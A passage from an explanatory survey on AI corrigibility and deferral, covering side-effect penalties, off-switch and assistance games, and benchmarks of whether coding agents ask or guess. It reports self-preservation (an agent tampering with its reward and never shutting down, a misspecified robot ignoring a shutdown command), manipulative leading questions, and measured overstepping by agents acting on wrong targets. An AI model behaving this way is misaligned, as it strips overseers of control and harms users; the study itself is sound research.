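### Penalizing the loss of options

An agent with a complete list of candidate value functions needs no special rule about irreversible steps. If an action rules out something that one of the candidates would later require, that already lowers the action's guaranteed value or raises its regret. But designers can rarely write such a list, so several proposals use a broad set of stand-in goals instead.

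The best known is attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still achieve for Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the penalty as

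PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|.

The agent divides this penalty by a scale, such as the sum of the Qᵢ(s, a₀), and subtracts λ times the result from its reward.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 on each if it did nothing. A short route to its destination earns 8 but breaks a vase, which lowers the first goal to 4. A long route earns 6 and uses some battery, which lowers the first goal to 9. The scaled penalties are 6/20 = 0.3 and 1/20 = 0.05. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 8, takes the long route if λ is between 8 and 120, and does nothing if λ is above 120.

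Random goals can be enough because a serious mistake tends to change what the agent could achieve for many goals at once. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue most goals can still do well on the right one after the designer corrects it. In the 2019 experiments, agents with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards did their tasks and avoided side effects that nobody had specified. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random reward function was enough for agents to avoid many side effects in larger environments, with modest overhead.

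The known failures mostly come from the choice of what to compare with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) covers three bad incentives:

- If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes made by others, such as a person eating food.
- If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own useful work. A robot paid to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back.
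- If it measures only whether it can return to the comparison state, then after one irreversible step further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment avoids all three, provided the penalty measures attainable utility or the reachability of many states. The 2018 paper doesn't claim this solves the whole problem, since there may be bad incentives nobody has thought of yet.

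*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) more directly rewards the agent for still being able to do tasks it might receive later. The basic version of this reward also fails. If one possible future task is to fetch an apple, an agent with nothing else to do gains by taking the apple from someone about to eat it. The paper shows that most distributions of future tasks create such an incentive. Its remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a baseline such as doing nothing.

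Attainable utility preservation still has two practical problems. The agent has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, and, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes, the original method has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on how often the agent will do harm. The penalty also doesn't match what deferral needs, because it protects the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals, while deferral requires the agent to keep open what the user might ask for. For example, a robot that can still reach every room may have lost the user's theater tickets.

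### When the answer is late or never comes

Now suppose the user may never reply, and unfinished preparation is worth only 3. The guaranteed value of preparing and waiting drops from 9 to 3, less than the compromise's 4. The compromise also has lower regret: without an answer, it falls 6 short of the best the agent could have done, while waiting falls 7 short.

The agent can do better by deciding in advance what to do if no answer arrives. At a deadline, it could flip a coin to choose which version to finish.

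| Plan | Value if the user replies | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Flip a coin now, then commit | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Prepare, stop if there is no reply | 9 | 3 |
| Prepare, flip a coin if there is no reply | 9 | 4.5 on average |

The fallback raises the guarantee above the compromise again, if we count an average over coin flips as a guarantee. It still doesn't beat committing at once, so an agent that plans for the worst case and regards silence as possible will not wait. To justify waiting, the agent needs some idea of how likely a reply is. Preparing beats an immediate coin flip if the chance of a reply is above 1/9 with the fallback, or above 1/3 without it.

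A coin flip is a poor fallback if a wrong guess does lasting harm. The agent should instead fall back on something that every candidate accepts, or prepare in a way that makes even unfinished work useful. If a rough draft with both versions side by side were worth 6, waiting would guarantee 6 even if no reply came.

Late answers are a milder version of the same problem. If each extra day takes away another unit, the waiting plan yields 9 − t when the answer arrives t days late, so waiting beats the immediate coin flip only if t is less than 4.

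This calculation assumes that the agent does nothing that depends on the answer until the answer arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when agents carry on without it. They removed a piece of information from each task, prevented the agent from asking for it, and then supplied it at a chosen point. The figures below are for tool-use tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions, and show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

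| When the agent gets the information | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after a tenth of the work helped a lot, but learning it after 70% didn't help. Very late information about inputs, such as which data source to use, was worse than none, though some of the groups behind these averages are small. Late information did help in code-repair tasks with a missing constraint, where success was 0.68 when the constraint arrived after 90% of the work and 0.56 when it never did. That result doesn't fit the paper's summary claim that any clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking.

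Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then

value of the answer at time t ≤ value of the answer at the start · (1 − C(t)).

An agent that works only on what every candidate needs keeps C(t) at zero, so by this bound a late answer could be worth as much as an early one, apart from the delay. The experiments measure how much an agent loses by guessing and don't test one that works only on these shared needs.

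Sometimes the user has no answer to give. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks for a module that retries failed payments. The owner hasn't realized that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. Asking whether the owner wants retries would not reveal this problem, but checking the payment records would. In 100 conversations between users and coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary, and 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. So an agent waiting for a reply can often look for the answer in the project.

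### When no action is acceptable to every candidate

Waiting is itself an action, and it may be unacceptable under some candidate w. Suppose a server's disk will be full in ten minutes, and the agent managing it doesn't know whether its user cares most about keeping the service running or about keeping every log file. Deleting logs is unacceptable if the user cares most about the logs, and letting the disk fill up is unacceptable if the user cares most about the service. No x satisfies the constraints for every w, so the adjustable problem has no solution.

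The agent can look for further actions, such as renting more storage, that may be acceptable under both candidates. If it finds none, it has to relax the constraints, for instance by choosing the action whose largest violation across all candidates is smallest. That requires a common scale for an hour without service and a day of lost logs, and the choice of action depends on how the designer sets that scale, as it does with regret. It is better for the user to give a standing instruction beforehand, such as to delete the oldest logs first.

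An agent that plans over several stages can also avoid this position. It should have asked when the disk was 80% full, while waiting for a reply was still acceptable to everyone.

### Influence on the answer

Suppose version B is harder to finish, so after preparation it is worth only 5 to a user who wants it, while A is still worth 9 to a user who wants A. The user is equally likely to want either version. The agent can ask a neutral question or a leading one that everybody answers with "A".

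| Question | Average value according to the reply | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 9 | 4.5 |

If the designer scores the agent by the user's reply, the agent does best to ask the leading question. Assistance games instead score the agent by what the user really wants, represented by fixed parameters θ that the agent can learn about but not change. The reply is only evidence about θ, so distorting it lowers the agent's score too.

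It doesn't settle everything, because an agent may be able to change what the user wants and not just what the user says. Counting only the wishes the user had before the conversation started would also exclude changes of mind that happen for good reasons, for instance because the agent told the user something they didn't know.

An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a stronger incentive to interfere. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can either shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward, which fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum. If the normal maximum is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Tampering is worth more than 2 · 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18, even if the agent earns nothing during the step when it tampers. Such an agent would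 never choose to shut down, however uncertain it is about the state of the world.

### An agent that has learned all it expects to learn

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that such a robot would do even better to learn what the human knows by observing them, and then act without deferring.

Suppose the robot's belief about the value U of its action starts as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each observation of the human gives U plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. After n observations, the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1), so deferring is worth at most 0.40/√(n + 1), even if the human never makes a mistake. If each request subtracts 0.05 from this value, the robot stops asking after at most 63 observations.

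Defenders of the approach can reply that by then there is no need to ask. A robot that has correctly learned U does what the human would have told it to do. *Human Control* (2023) proves a result of this kind for assistance games. The agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, provided that

- the agent has learned what the human wants from its observations,
- its own decision determines whether it shuts down,
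- the human never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better, and
- the agent knows everything the human has observed.

The agent in this theorem is certain about what the human wants. It complies because its information is right and the request agrees with that information. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent's information is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs such cases, in which errors in the set of reward functions that the robot considers possible can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game.) Suppose the robot thinks that its action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, while the true value is −20. The robot believes that a rational human would always allow the action, so it expects to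 gain nothing by waiting. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting reduces the value the robot expects by 0.05 · 8.4 = 0.42. If the human does reach for the switch, the robot has to attribute this to human error, because the action is good under every reward function it considers possible.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the same point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color and may well ask, but every option it considers involves paperclips, so it never asks whether anyone wants them.

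A designer can make the robot more cautious by adding a candidate under which the action is harmful. If the robot gives 5% probability to a value of −20 and scales down the other two, deferring is worth 0.55, even with a human who errs 5% of the time. But the designer has to think of that candidate, and later evidence may lead the robot to dismiss it. Carey therefore recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module is correct, rather than the whole set of candidates and their probabilities. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such systems.

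An agent that takes only actions that are acceptable under every candidate has the same weakness, because it is safe only if one of the candidates is right.

### Do current agents ask or guess?

How language-model agents handle incomplete instructions shows how close they come to deferring decisions, though they don't explicitly solve an adjustable robust problem. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from software problems and found that models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the models interacted with the user, performance improved by up to 74%.

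Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents become more careful when more is at stake. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where nobody can undo a mistake. The agents ran without human approval of individual actions.

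| Software and model | Acted | Asked | Wrong target or too broad an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |

The percentages are shares of all runs. Agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Their actions were entirely correct 68% of the time when the target was named precisely and 9% of the time when the description was vaguest.

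The agents hardly reacted to irreversibility, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The second figure should be much lower according to the marsh calculation. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent a specific missing fact to ask about, which a dangerous action does not. The models tested were small, and the results also depended on the surrounding software, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

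*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It combined five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and ran every combination three times on each of seven versions of 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. One version of each task is complete, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. An agent succeeds if it finishes the task and respects the constraints of the complete version.

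| Version | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if the agents' questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete version. The agents asked often enough when the goal was missing to triple their estimated success rate. When the constraints were missing, they finished the task as often as with complete instructions but hardly ever asked. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in roughly 4% of those runs.

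The zero in the table is the most worrying result for deferral. An agent notices a missing goal because it can't continue without one, but a missing constraint doesn't stop the work, so the agent may never find out that it had a question to ask. The zero shouldn't be read as misconduct, since it is harsh to hold an agent to a rule that nobody has told it.

When agents ask, they tend to ask late. In a separate part of their study, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask at any point, in 100 sessions each. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. By then, asking about a missing goal has lost most of its benefit.

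Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train the model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. The other rewards asking when the request is ambiguous and penalizes asking when it isn't.

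Better questions alone wouldn't help with requirements that the user doesn't know about. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of that kind, where the code and records contain everything the instruction leaves out. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Allowing up to four attempts, with feedback after each on what went wrong, did not close the gap.

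Data from real use look somewhat better. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to seek approval before acting (11%). Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

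The same report estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible, so an agent that paused before each one would stop about 8 times in 1,000 actions. That seems a minor interruption, and users may also consider these rare requests more carefully than requests for approval at every step. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users grant 93% of approval requests.

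### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to the idea of deferral. On long tasks, it advises Claude to look for ways to ask a human a question while it continues to work, and to make its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

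OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and is meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether to interrupt someone over a step that is probably fine is often difficult.

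Rules of this kind work only if the model identifies a step as risky. OpenAI has given its always-on agents, called dots, a safeguard outside the model's judgment. Users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).
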